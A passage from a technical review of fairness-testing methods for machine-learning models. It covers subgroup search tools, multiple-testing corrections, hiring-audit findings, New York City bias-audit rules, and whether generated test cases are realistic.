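Checking only the 20 large groups can miss disparities between the subgroups within them, because averages can hide these differences. Suppose a lender approves 70% of younger men and older women, but only 30% of older men and younger women. If the four subgroups are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for men, women, younger people and older people alike. Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019) give a similar invented example in *FairVis*, where accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% for every group defined by one feature but falls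 to 40% in one subgroup defined by two. They also cite a study of commercial programs that infer a person's gender from a photograph. Overall accuracy was around 90%, but it was nearly 100% for lighter-skinned men and as low as 65% for darker-skinned women.

### Listing subgroups by rules

Zhang and Wang (2022), in *TESTSGD*, introduced a tool, TestSGD, that lists subgroups systematically and estimates a gap for each. It needs only the network's outputs and works as follows:

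1. It writes rules for each protected attribute. A rule for race can allow any set of races, so five races give 30 rules. For age, the tool divides the range into ten equal intervals, and a rule covers one interval or several neighbouring ones.
2. It combines the rules, using at most one per attribute, into rule sets such as "white men aged 40 to 59".
3. It keeps the rule sets that at least 5% of the training records satisfy.
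4. For each remaining rule set, it enlarges the sample by taking real records and changing one unprotected feature slightly, usually by 1. It does this both for members of the subgroup and for everyone else.
5. It runs the network on at least 1,000 records of each kind and subtracts one rate from the other. It continues sampling until the margin of error is at most 5 points.
6. It ranks the rule sets by the size of the gap.

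If $p$ and $q$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of records of each kind, the margin of error is

$$\epsilon = z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} + z\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

In the paper's example, the network predicts a high income for 283 of 1,000 white men aged 40 to 59 and for 91 of 1,000 other people, a gap of 19.2 percentage points. The two rates have margins of error of 2.8 and 1.8 points, each at 95% confidence. Their sum gives a margin of 4.6 points for the gap, with a confidence of 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Adding the margins is cautious, because the usual formula for a difference takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 3.3 points at 95% confidence.

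Zhang and Wang tested six-layer networks on six tabular datasets and two other networks on text. The table shows the largest gap in each.

| Dataset and predicted label | Subgroup | Rate in subgroup | Rate for the rest | Gap in points | Rule sets tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | White or Asian-Pacific men aged 40–79 | 29.9% | 9.7% | 20.2 | 880 |
| Bank Marketing, opens a deposit | Customers aged 10–89 | 3.3% | 41.5% | 38.2 | 34 |
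| German Credit, credit rating | Women aged 60–69 | 72.5% | 50.6% | 21.9 | 53 |
| COMPAS, high risk | Men over 40, Hispanic or "other race" | 20.7% | 83.1% | 62.4 | 1,590 |
| Law School, passes the bar exam | Asian or black men | 84.5% | 99.5% | 15.0 | 17 |
| Crime, violent community | At least 40% of women divorced, at most 80% of residents white | 83.8% | 23.2% | 60.7 | 13,282 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic | Comments with "gay" and "taoist" | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.5 | 732 |
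| IMDB film reviews, positive | Reviews with "european" and "young" | 56.0% | 49.4% | 6.6 | 876 |

The searches took between 18 seconds (Law School) and 19 hours (IMDB).

Some of these gaps are less alarming than they look. The Bank Marketing subgroup includes nearly every customer and is compared with people aged 90 or over. The 5% minimum applies to the subgroup but not to the rest, so the 41.5% figure probably comes from slightly altered copies of a few very old customers. The COMPAS gap favours the subgroup, since the network rates those men as high risk far less often than other defendants. TestSGD uses the absolute difference, so readers need the two rates to see which group's is higher.

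The error bound also covers only the uncertainty from drawing a limited number of altered records, not the uncertainty from having few people in a subgroup. The version of German Credit in these experiments has 600 records, so a subgroup at the 5% minimum has 30 members. A thousand altered versions of their records still reflect only those 30 people. For 30 independent people, a rate of 72.5% has a margin of error of about 16 points, compared with less than 3 for 1,000.

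The minimum subgroup size can determine whether the tool finds anything. On Law School, the largest gap was 16.3 points with a minimum of 1%, for black men alone. It was 15.0 points with a minimum of 5%, but fell to 1.0 with 10% because the search no longer included the smaller subgroups. On COMPAS, the tool reported no rule sets with a minimum of 20%, which looks like a fault, since "male" alone should easily qualify. Zhang and Wang suggest that lawmakers should probably set this threshold.

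Themis, whose group score compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates, found larger gaps than TestSGD on Adult and COMPAS and smaller ones on Bank Marketing, German Credit and Law School. It did not finish on Crime within 24 hours. If both tools used the same inputs and the same basic groups, TestSGD's gap could never be larger than Themis's, because TestSGD compares a subgroup's rate with the rate for everyone else, and both rates are averages over those groups. Most of TestSGD's 38.2-point gap on Bank Marketing, where Themis found 8.4, must therefore come from differences in the inputs or the age ranges.

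### Trees and clusters

*FairTest*, which Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues presented in 2015, is a different tool from the 2026 one of the same name. It generates no inputs. The developer supplies a table of real users with their attributes and the program's outputs, and the tool grows a decision tree to choose which users to look at. It tries splitting the users by each feature and chooses the split that gives the strongest average association between the protected attribute and the output. It then repeats this within each part. By default, it stops after five splits or when a part would have fewer than 100 users.

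The researchers tried this on a simulation of an office retailer's prices, in which customers within 20 miles of a competitor's shop got a discount. Across the United States, 6% of both lower-income and higher-income customers paid the high price. Among white Californians, 8% of lower-income customers and 4% of higher-income customers paid it. Among black men in New York, the figures were 4% and 1% respectively. The simulation didn't set prices by income, but distance from a competitor's shop acted as a proxy for it.

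The guided search found associations as strong as those found by an unguided search, while examining between an eighth and a quarter as many subgroups. But it is greedy, so it can miss a gap that appears only after two splits. Suppose a program favours women among young city dwellers and older country dwellers, and favours men by the same amount in the other two subgroups. If the four subgroups are equally large, splitting by age or place alone reveals no gap between the sexes, so the tree stops before it reaches them.

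The tool can also check whether another factor accounts for a gap. In its test sample of Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions data, the university had admitted 48% of men and 32% of women. When the tool compared men and women within each department, the overall difference was not statistically significant. Only one department had a significant gap, and it favored women, admitting 85% of them and 63% of men. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. The developer, not the tool, decides whether department is an acceptable explanation for the gap.

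FairVis is a more visual tool, in which the user can choose subgroups to inspect or let the tool suggest some by clustering similar records. To describe a cluster, the tool calculates each feature's entropy, which is 0 when all members share one value and higher when the values are mixed, and picks the features with low entropy. For a two-value feature, an even split gives 1 bit and a cluster that is 99% male gives 0.08, so "male" becomes part of the description. The user then sorts the clusters by a measure such as accuracy or false positive rate, and can look up similar subgroups to see which feature makes the difference.

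FairVis suggests subgroups by clustering people by what they have in common, without considering how the model treats them, so its suggestions will leave out a badly treated subgroup that does not form its own cluster. Slice Finder, an earlier tool, starts from the model's mistakes and adds features until it reaches subgroups with significantly higher loss. FairVis has the advantage that users can rank subgroups by any of ten measures, but they have to filter out small subgroups by eye, using a slider for size.

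### Telling a gap from chance

Among black men in New York, the pricing simulation gave the high price to 52 of 1,253 lower-income customers and 8 of 945 higher-income ones. The gap is 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.6). The interval excludes 0, so this would be convincing evidence of a gap if the tester had examined only that subgroup.

A statistically significant gap is less convincing when the tester has examined thousands of subgroups. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where there is no gap, so testing 3,124 subgroups of a perfectly fair model would produce about 156 false alarms. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A gap then has to be 4.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and detecting a gap of the same size takes almost five times as many people.

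Less severe corrections sort the p-values from smallest to largest, where each p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. The Holm–Bonferroni method compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests $m$, the next with 0.05 divided by $m - 1$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it reports. It finds the largest p-value that is at most 0.05 times its rank divided by $m$, then reports that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value. The table applies both methods to five invented p-values.

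| p-value | Uncorrected (limit) | Bonferroni (limit) | Holm–Bonferroni (limit) | Benjamini–Hochberg (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | gap (0.05) | gap (0.01) | gap (0.01) | gap (0.01) |
| 0.012 | gap (0.05) | none (0.01) | gap (0.0125) | gap (0.02) |
| 0.018 | gap (0.05) | none (0.01) | none (0.0167) | gap (0.03) |
| 0.045 | gap (0.05) | none (0.01) | none | none (0.04) |
| 0.600 | none (0.05) | none (0.01) | none | none (0.05) |

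Tramèr and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction and test each subgroup on records that were not used to build the tree. They need separate records because the tree selects subgroups with large gaps, and some of those gaps will be due to chance. In the pricing simulation, the tree produced 224 subgroups, of which 100 passed the corrected test. The tool reported the 21 that showed a stronger effect than the larger groups containing them. On Adult, the tree produced 108 subgroups, 57 passed and the tool reported 10. When the researchers planted ten disparities among about a million synthetic users, the tool reported no false ones, but it often missed weak disparities in small subgroups.

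Zhang and Wang do not correct for the number of rule sets they tested, even on Crime, where they tested 13,282. Sampling error cannot explain a 60-point gap with a 5-point margin of error, but it is a more serious concern for the text models, whose largest gaps, out of hundreds tested, are only about 6.5 points. The largest estimates also tend to be too high, as with Themis's group scores.

All these tests concern rates. A model that predicts a number, such as a salary or an exam grade, needs a different one. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, measure how far people's records would have to move, without anyone changing group, before the model met a chosen fairness criterion. If the criterion is equal average predictions and the model is a linear regression, their statistic simplifies to

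$$T = \frac{p_0\,p_1\,\Delta^2}{\lVert\rho\rVert^2}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the data, $\Delta$ is the gap between their average predictions, and $\rho$ is the list of feature weights. Suppose the groups are equally large, the gap is 2 points, and the only feature has a weight of 0.5. To close the gap, each prediction has to move 1 point towards the other group's average. Each person's feature therefore has to change by 2, and $T$ is $2^2 = 4$.

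The test multiplies $T$ by the number of records and compares the result with what chance would produce if the model were fair. In this linear case, the feature weights cancel out, so the test amounts to an ordinary comparison of two averages. The method differs more from that comparison for nonlinear models and for other criteria, such as equal errors.

In simulations, the new test took 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 35.9 seconds for a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap can arise by chance. The new test raised fewer false alarms but was slightly worse at detecting gaps in samples of fewer than about 130.

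Li and colleagues then predicted Portuguese pupils' final grades in Portuguese and mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 20, with six regression models that did not receive the pupil's sex. The test found a significant gap between girls and boys in all six models' predictions for Portuguese, but in none for mathematics. Five of the models predicted average Portuguese grades 0.25 to 0.38 points higher for girls. The sixth predicted an average only 0.07 points higher for boys, yet its p-value was 0.01. A gap that small may be real, but it is too small to matter much to a pupil. On a second dataset, of house prices in Boston, the test found significant gaps between more and less polluted areas at every pollution threshold the researchers used to separate them.

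### A hiring tool that passes on average

The best recent evidence that averages conceal disparity comes from real hiring decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games for one vendor, pymetrics, whose models recommended or rejected them based on how they played. The researchers wanted to know what happens when many employers depend on the same few tools (Stanford, 2026).

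The researchers applied the 80% rule from US employment law, counting a gap only if it was also statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of black applicants. The lowest ratio to the white rate is 0.90, so every group passes.

US guidelines apply to each job separately, however, and the results for single positions were different.

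| Group | Positions tested | Failed, uncorrected | Failed, with Benjamini–Hochberg correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction removes about 40% of the failures for black applicants and nearly all of those for Hispanic applicants. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figures but note that the uncorrected ones may be just as relevant to regulators, who can investigate a single employer. After correction, 25.9% of black applicants' applications and 14.7% of Asian applicants' went to positions that failed for their group. If these applicants had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have passed.

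Bana, quoted in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), compares the pattern to a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. An average can also hide gaps that all run in the same direction, because mild gaps at most positions can dilute severe ones at a tenth of them. Even grouping the positions by occupation hid the failures, except in architecture and engineering.

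About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 did, so they think they have underestimated the problem. They could not measure how well applicants would have done the job, so a failed ratio justifies an investigation but does not prove illegal discrimination. The result is striking because pymetrics says it tries to remove such gaps from each model before use.

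### What New York's audits measure

New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023. An employer may use an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, 2023).

The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* requires auditors to calculate the impact ratio, a version of statistical parity that divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. They must do this for sexes, for races and ethnicities, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median instead of the selection rate. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. For example,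 half of each group might score above the median while the top 5%, whom the employer interviews, all come from one group.

The rule sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require confidence intervals. In one of its examples, an employer selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data but must still publish their sizes and selection rates.

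The example also combines applicants from several employers into one table. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not separate positions, so the pymetrics models could pass in a combined table and still fail at a tenth of positions. They recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position. This would create more small groups and more tests, so auditors would need to correct for multiple testing.

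### Why so few tools search for groups

Among 100 papers, the 2024 version of the survey by Chen and colleagues lists only two search-based tools for group measures, TestSGD and FairVis. Of the two, only TestSGD creates new inputs.

One reason is the number of model runs required. Testing for a discriminatory pair can take as few as two, while TestSGD needs at least 2,000 for each rule set, or more than 26 million for Crime. Gradients also help less, because they show how to change one record to affect the model's output, but not which description of people to try next. Measures based on error rates need true outcomes, which invented people don't have.

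Newer work mostly improves how tools measure groups that the tester has already named. Examples are Li and colleagues' test and the 2025 method that estimates extreme cases in each group. HyFair, also from 2025, uses rules to describe whole regions of the input domain, but it searches those regions for individual discrimination.

A gap between groups is also difficult to measure because, unlike a discriminatory pair, it depends on how common each kind of person is. A tool that generates members of a group has to generate them in realistic proportions, or it will measure the gap for an unrealistic population.

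## Do the generated cases describe people who could exist?

A search that changes features one at a time can produce a combination of values that no real person has. In the Adult dataset, ages run from 17 to 90 and education levels include a doctorate, so a tool may test a 17-year-old with a doctorate. *Latent Imitator* gives the example of a 10-year-old whose loan the model approves. The objection to such cases is that they reveal little about how a model treats its actual applicants.

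Changing the protected attribute can cause a similar problem. Adult has a relationship field whose values include "husband" and "wife". If a tester changes only the sex in a real married man's record, the twin is a woman listed as a husband.

### Implausible records and implausible twins

Either member of a pair can be implausible, or both.

| Starting record | Twin with only sex changed | Implausible |
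|---|---|---|
| Man of 45, husband | Woman of 45, husband | twin |
| Woman of 45, husband | Man of 45, husband | starting record |
| Man of 17, unmarried, doctorate | Woman of 17, unmarried, doctorate | both |
| Man of 45, unmarried | Woman of 45, unmarried | neither |

Keeping each value within its permitted range, as ADF's clipping does, prevents none of this, because every value in the table is valid by itself and only the combinations are wrong. Adult's relationship field has six values, so if a tool draws all values with equal probability, a third of its pairs will contain a female husband or a male wife. Starting from real records avoids implausible starting points, at least until the search alters them, but every real husband is still paired with an implausible copy whose sex has been changed.

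An implausible twin can make the test falsely report discrimination or miss it. Suppose a lender awards points and approves any applicant with at least one point.

| Rule | Married man | Only sex changed | Sex changed and "husband" changed to "wife" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for men, 1 point for wives | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 point for husbands | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule that gives points to men and wives treats married men and married women alike, but the usual test reports discrimination against a woman who cannot exist. The rule does disadvantage unmarried women, which a test on unmarried applicants would show. The rule that gives points only to husbands refuses every wife, but the usual test reports no discrimination.

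### Reasons to test implausible cases anyway

If two inputs differ only in sex and get different decisions, the model uses sex, whether or not anyone resembles those inputs. One such pair is enough to show that the model violates a requirement not to use sex at all. But it is weak evidence of harm, because almost any network that receives the attribute will treat some pair of possible inputs differently. FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks it checked.

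Testing only plausible people can also hide discrimination. Suppose an employer has never promoted a woman to its top grade. A tool that judges plausibility from the employer's records would reject a woman at that grade as unrealistic, so nobody would find out whether the model treats her like a man at the same grade. Measurements of apparent discrimination carry the same risk because they depend on the population the tester chooses. Du and Chen impose no constraints that involve the protected attribute, for the related reason that such constraints may themselves be discriminatory. They give the example of very talented students in some countries who graduate from university at a very young age.

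This is a good argument for testing people who are rare but conceivable, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. It does not extend to records that contradict the meaning of the dataset's own codes, such as a female husband.

Deployed systems receive contradictory records, for example when an online form lets people fill in sex and relationship separately, or when a clerk types 17 instead of 71. Knowing how the model treats these records is therefore useful. But a fairness search does not produce errors in the same proportions as people do, and a developer can usually handle contradictory records by rejecting them before they reach the model.

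There is some evidence against the objection's other suggestion, that unrealistic inputs exaggerate discrimination. *Latent Imitator* changes the protected attribute in random inputs and in real records, then compares how often a network's decision changes. Five of its results are below.

| Dataset and attribute | Random inputs that are discriminatory | Real records that are discriminatory |
|---|---|---|
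| Adult, race | 7.13% | 16.31% |
| Adult, age | 10.72% | 26.92% |
| German Credit, age | 41.96% | 42.17% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 25.79% | 27.94% |
| Medical expenditure, sex | 7.78% | 11.72% |

On the Adult dataset, the network appeared less than half as discriminatory on random inputs as on real people's records, possibly because a network's decision boundary tends to run close to most of its training data, and a small change is most likely to reverse a decision near that boundary. Even when a record is real, its twin with a different protected attribute may be implausible, especially when that attribute is age. Testing on real records takes little compute and needs no generator, but its main limitation is that it covers only the people in the dataset.

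### Generating records that resemble the data

LIMI, the tool from *Latent Imitator*, tries to produce new records that look like real ones. It uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a record, and a discriminator tries to tell those records from real ones. After training, nearby latent vectors should produce similar and mostly realistic records. LIMI then searches among the latent vectors instead of altering the features directly:

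1. It draws a million latent vectors, turns them into records and runs the tested model on each.
2. It keeps the records on which the model is at least 70% confident and balances the two decisions. It then fits a flat boundary, $w \cdot z + b = 0$, that separates the latent vectors of approved records from those of refused ones.
3. It moves each of the million vectors straight onto this boundary in a single step.
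4. It adds two more candidates, one on each side of the boundary, because the real boundary is probably curved.
5. It turns the candidates into records and changes the protected attribute in each, stopping at the first discriminatory instance among the three.

With $w$ and $b$ scaled so that $w$ has length 1, the move in step 3 is

$$z_0 = z - (w \cdot z + b)\,w$$

Suppose latent vectors have two numbers and the boundary is $w \cdot z + b = 0$, with $w = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $b = -1$. The vector $(2,\ 1)$ is at a distance of $1.2 + 0.8 - 1 = 1$ from the boundary, so LIMI moves it to $(1.4,\ 0.2)$. With the usual offset of 0.3, the extra candidates are $(1.58,\ 0.44)$ and $(1.22,\ -0.04)$.

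The flat boundary approximates the model's real one. On Adult, it ranked a randomly chosen approved record above a randomly chosen refused one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On German Credit, which had only 600 records, it scored 68%. Errors in the boundary waste tests but cause no false alarms, because LIMI checks every pair on the real model. When the researchers replaced the fitted boundary on Adult with a random one, the average number of cases LIMI found fell from 56,637 to 8,418.

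The paper measures naturalness by comparing a set of discriminatory instances with the original dataset. The score gives equal weight to how closely the distributions of individual columns match and how closely the relationships between pairs of columns match. A perfect match scores 100%. The table gives averages over seven combinations of dataset and attribute, all on neural networks.

| Tool | Naturalness | Instances found in up to an hour |
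|---|---|---|
| SG | 48.6% | 8,121 |
| ExpGA | 55.3% | 49,981 |
| Aequitas | 58.3% | 2,451 |
| EIDIG | 69.0% | 8,222 |
| ADF | 69.1% | 7,987 |
| NeuronFair | 69.4% | 8,301 |
| LIMI | 81.3% | 149,711 |

LIMI generated the most cases, and its cases were also the most natural. Its lead in the number of cases was smaller on random forests, where it found about twice as many as ExpGA.

The naturalness score describes the whole set of records, so it doesn't show whether any particular record is possible. Adult has 13 features here, which make 78 pairs of columns. Suppose a fifth of the generated records were female husbands or male wives and everything else matched the data. The score for that pair would fall by about 20 points, but the overall score would fall by only about 0.1 points. A perfect score is also the wrong target, because if a model discriminates mainly against part-time workers,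 a realistic set of its victims should contain a larger share of part-time workers than the population does.

The researchers also tested whether classifiers could tell generated records from real ones, and measured how far each generated record was from the nearest real one. LIMI did best on these checks too. But all the checks were statistical, and nobody asked people such as loan officers whether the records described believable applicants.

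LIMI's twins are no more realistic than those of other tools, because on tabular data LIMI also changes only the protected attribute. Its generator also learns from the same data as the tested model. If those data contain hardly any women in well-paid trades, the generator will produce few of them, and the test will rarely check how the model treats them. Bias in the data therefore affects which people LIMI tests, but it does not justify any discriminatory decision LIMI finds.

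### Allowing small differences between the twins

*RULER* (Tao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) criticises ADF and EIDIG for not limiting how far they change a record, so that a 50-year-old borrower can become a 10-year-old. Before retraining, ADF and EIDIG label each generated record by a vote among several models trained without the protected attributes. Tao and colleagues found that this label differed from the original record's label for more than 40% of the generated records, and they conclude that those cases are not real discriminatory instances.

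The vote shows that the search has turned the original applicant into someone who probably merits a different decision. The new applicant may still be realistic, and if changing their sex reverses the model's decision, the pair still meets the usual definition of individual discrimination. The 40% is therefore better evidence that the original labels no longer fit, which matters for retraining, than that these people couldn't exist.

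RULER's remedy is to stay close to real records and relax the definition. It compares a record $x$ with a changed record $x'$ that may have any valid protected values and slightly different unprotected ones:

$$|x_i - x'_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every unprotected feature } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \ne f(x')$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is the usual definition. A larger $\epsilon$ brings it closer to the broad principle that similar people should get similar decisions. It also makes searching easier, because RULER doesn't have to keep the twins identical in every other feature. Tao and colleagues report that RULER generates cases 10 to 15 times faster than earlier tools.

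The drawback is that a failure no longer shows that the protected attribute made a difference. The repaired toy network, for example, ignores group membership and approves applicants in income bands 4 and 5. If $\epsilon$ is one band, an applicant from group 0 in band 3 and one from group 1 in band 4 count as similar, but the network rejects the first and approves the second. The table shows the share of the 12 inputs that fail under each definition.

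| Network | Usual definition | Relaxed definition, one band allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, favours group 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Repaired, ignores the group | 0 | 1/3 |

Any model that refuses some people and approves others has a boundary, and people close to it on either side will fail the relaxed test if $\epsilon$ is large enough. This is less of a problem for RULER, which uses the cases to train models that are stable under small changes. Using the relaxed count to measure discrimination requires comparing it with the number of decisions that change when the features move by the same amount but the group stays the same.

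The bound also doesn't apply to the protected attributes, which can take any valid value. Age is a protected attribute in the Adult dataset, so RULER can still turn a 50-year-old with a doctorate into a 17-year-old who has a doctorate.

### Changing the features that depend on the protected attribute

A more direct fix is to make the twin consistent. Akash and colleagues change the protected attribute together with any features that logically depend on it, so a husband becomes a wife when his sex changes. This produces the comparison in the last column of the lender's table. Someone has to write down the dependencies, but for cases like this they follow from what the codes mean.

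Other dependencies are causal. In Akash and colleagues' invented hiring program, a lower college rank is better. The program hires anyone whose rank is at most 5, or whose years of experience minus rank is above −5. It hires an applicant with 13 years of experience and a rank of 16, because 13 − 16 = −3. In the example's model of the population, belonging to one ethnic group raises the rank by 5. If this applicant belonged to that group, their rank would be 21 and the program would reject them, because 13 − 21 = −8.

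The 5 is exact because the model is invented. With real data, someone has to estimate that number, and an error can change the verdict. An estimate of 1 instead of 5 would give this applicant a score of −4 and hide the discrimination. Counterfactual fairness has the same weakness.

Du and Chen's tool, CausalFT, estimates causal relations from the training data but uses them mainly to guide the search. It is a layer on top of an existing generator:

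1. An algorithm called LiNGAM estimates a graph of which features influence which others and the outcome.
2. Among the unprotected features that the protected attribute influences directly, CausalFT picks the one with the largest estimated effect. For race in Law School, this is the score on the law school entrance test, with an effect of 4.75 against 2.29 for the runner-up. For sex in Adult, it is relationship.
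3. The generator lets this feature differ between the twins, along with the protected attribute, and changes only the remaining features as it searches.
4. CausalFT then looks for a real test record that differs from a generated one only in the protected attribute. It discards generated records for which it finds no such partner.

The relaxed definition in step 3 therefore only guides the search, and the final pairs meet the usual definition. As a result, one member of each pair is a real person, and the other is that person with a single attribute changed. The search may change "husband" to "wife", but both members of the final pair must have the same relationship value, so a pair can again include a female husband.

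The reported success of step 4 is hard to explain. On KDD, with sex as the protected attribute, CausalFT repaired about 81% of the pairs that failed the usual definition on one of the networks. The test set has about 85,000 records, and the chance that a uniformly drawn record matches one of them on every unprotected feature is about 4 in 100 billion. The search starts from real records, which makes a match more likely, but it then changes many of their features.

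CausalFT helped in 93% of Du and Chen's cases, but many of the gains were small. The cases cover two neural networks, a logistic regression and a random forest. The table shows the success rates on one of the neural networks, with sex as the protected attribute in the Adult dataset. BREAM is another black-box generator.

| Generator | Alone | With CausalFT |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| EIDIG | 30.8% | 30.1% |
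| NeuronFair | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| SG | 22.6% | 24.8% |
| ExpGA | 26.7% | 24.9% |
| BREAM | 25.0% | 26.6% |

The largest gain Du and Chen highlight is 420 more discriminatory instances among 10,000 generated inputs. Choosing the feature by its causal effect did better than choosing it by correlation in 64% of cases, and made little or no difference in most of the others.

None of the paper's three metrics measures realism. One is the success rate, and the other two measure gaps between groups in the generated inputs, with a larger gap counted as a better result. These two metrics account for two thirds of the 1,296 cases. Because the generated inputs describe an invented population, a larger gap doesn't mean that CausalFT has found more disparity among real people.

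The causal graph is also questionable. LiNGAM assumes that relationships are linear and no feature influences itself through a loop. Du and Chen checked its stability by repeating the analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets. The graphs differed by 1.6 edges on average, fewer than with two other algorithms. But an algorithm can make the same mistake every time. In the graph for Adult, age influences marital status, which in turn influences gender. The second link is wrong, since getting married does not change a person's sex, and it probably reflects who was in the census sample. A tool that used this graph to build realistic twins would repeat the error. In CausalFT, such an error mostly makes the tool miss some cases of discrimination, because it checks the final pairs on the model.

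*Testing for Causal Fairness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts from the related problem that many combinations of attributes have too little data behind them. Its test changes one protected attribute and compares the distributions of the model's outputs before and after the change. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 and reports unfairness only if the score is significantly above a chosen tolerance. The other features stay the same, so the twins are no more realistic than before. Comparing distributions would also miss the discrimination by the four-profile lender from the second section, because its opposing differences cancel out.

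## What do counts of discriminatory cases show, and does retraining on them help?

The number of discriminatory cases would be hard to interpret even if every generated case described a believable person. Papers usually compare tools by the number of distinct discriminatory instances found, the success rate, the number found per second, and the variety of the instances. Du and Chen treat each distinct instance as one "fairness bug", but in ordinary software a bug is a fault in the program, and one fault can make thousands of inputs fail.

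### One fault, thousands of cases

Suppose two lenders each use six unprotected fields, each with a whole-number value from 0 to 9, so there are a million possible profiles. The second lender's rule is contrived, but it makes the counting easy.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Treats men and women differently when | field 1 is 3 and field 2 is 7 | the six values add up to a multiple of 10 |
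| Discriminatory profiles | 10,000 (1%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Local steps that succeed | about two thirds | none |

The local search starts from one discriminatory profile, changes a random field by 1, and returns to the last discriminatory profile it found whenever a step fails. With lender A, about two thirds of the steps change one of the four fields that don't matter, so 1,000 steps produce hundreds of distinct instances, all from the same fault. With lender B, every step changes the total by 1 and fails. The search makes lender A look much worse, although lender B discriminates on ten times as many profiles.

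Real networks show a similar concentration. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash and colleagues trained decision trees to describe where ExpGA found discriminatory instances for 12 networks trained on Adult. For seven of the networks, one rule covered at least half the instances, and two of those rules had only two conditions. A region that broad may contain more than one fault, but a developer would learn more from the rule than from thousands of separate records.

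Zhao and colleagues show how easily a tool can raise its count once it has located the regions where a model discriminates. Their tool, BoxQTE, maps these regions exactly for a tree ensemble and then draws a million inputs from them. For age in German Credit, only 0.04% of inputs are discriminatory, but BoxQTE's success rate was almost 100%. It found 999,987 discriminatory instances in 31.7 seconds, while the best of four other tools found 1,930 in an hour.

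### Duplicates, seeds and budgets

Zhang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before comparing ADF with Aequitas. Assuming every local search ran its full 1,000 steps, about 61% of the inputs Aequitas generated were distinct, compared with 74% for ADF. Removing exact duplicates still leaves near-copies, since two records that differ by one working hour a week count as two.

The choice of seeds also changes the count. Agarwal and colleagues ran 600 tests for age discrimination on German Credit and found 45 discriminatory instances when they took seeds from each cluster in turn, but 35 when they took them in ordinary sequence. A comparison of two search methods therefore needs to use the same seeds for both, unless seed selection is part of the comparison.

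Counts also depend on the search budget. Allowing a fixed number of local steps per starting point, as in ADF's comparison with Aequitas, favours tools that find many starting points, while a fixed time limit favours efficient software. When Zhang and colleagues gave ADF and the symbolic tool SG 500 seconds each to search for sex discrimination on Adult, ADF found 4,164 instances and SG found 280. Their success rates were almost the same, at 18.1% and 18.9%, so ADF's lead came from trying more than 15 times as many inputs.

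Diversity is the measure closest to what a developer needs, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. Wang and colleagues and the developers of ADF take seeds from different clusters to encourage diversity, while Fan and colleagues compare the area that each tool's cases cover on a plot. Neither method estimates how many separate faults a tool has found. Counting the distinct regions that a tool reaches would come closer, but it would require a rule for where one region ends and the next begins.

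### Where rankings change

When other researchers compared the methods, they did not reproduce some of the reported rankings. EIDIG's reported lead in the number of discriminatory instances found mostly disappeared in later studies, as did NeuronFair's speed advantage over EIDIG.

*Fairness Invariants* provides a newer comparison, in which three tools searched the same 12 Adult networks for an hour each. LIMI found the most instances on all 12, followed by ExpGA and then Themis. This is the same order as in earlier results, but LIMI's lead was smaller, with a total 1.9 times ExpGA's compared with three times in LIMI's own paper.

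The order of the networks changed. The table shows five of the 12 networks under the paper's labels, with each one's rank among all 12 in brackets, where 1 means the most instances.

| Network | Themis | ExpGA | LIMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 7,173 (12) | 26,647 (3) | 38,049 (7) |
| AC2 | 7,532 (6) | 27,002 (2) | 29,132 (11) |
| AC9 | 8,348 (1) | 20,006 (11) | 51,399 (3) |
| AC11 | 7,808 (2) | 16,445 (12) | 65,598 (2) |
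| AC12 | 7,667 (3) | 23,401 (5) | 74,169 (1) |

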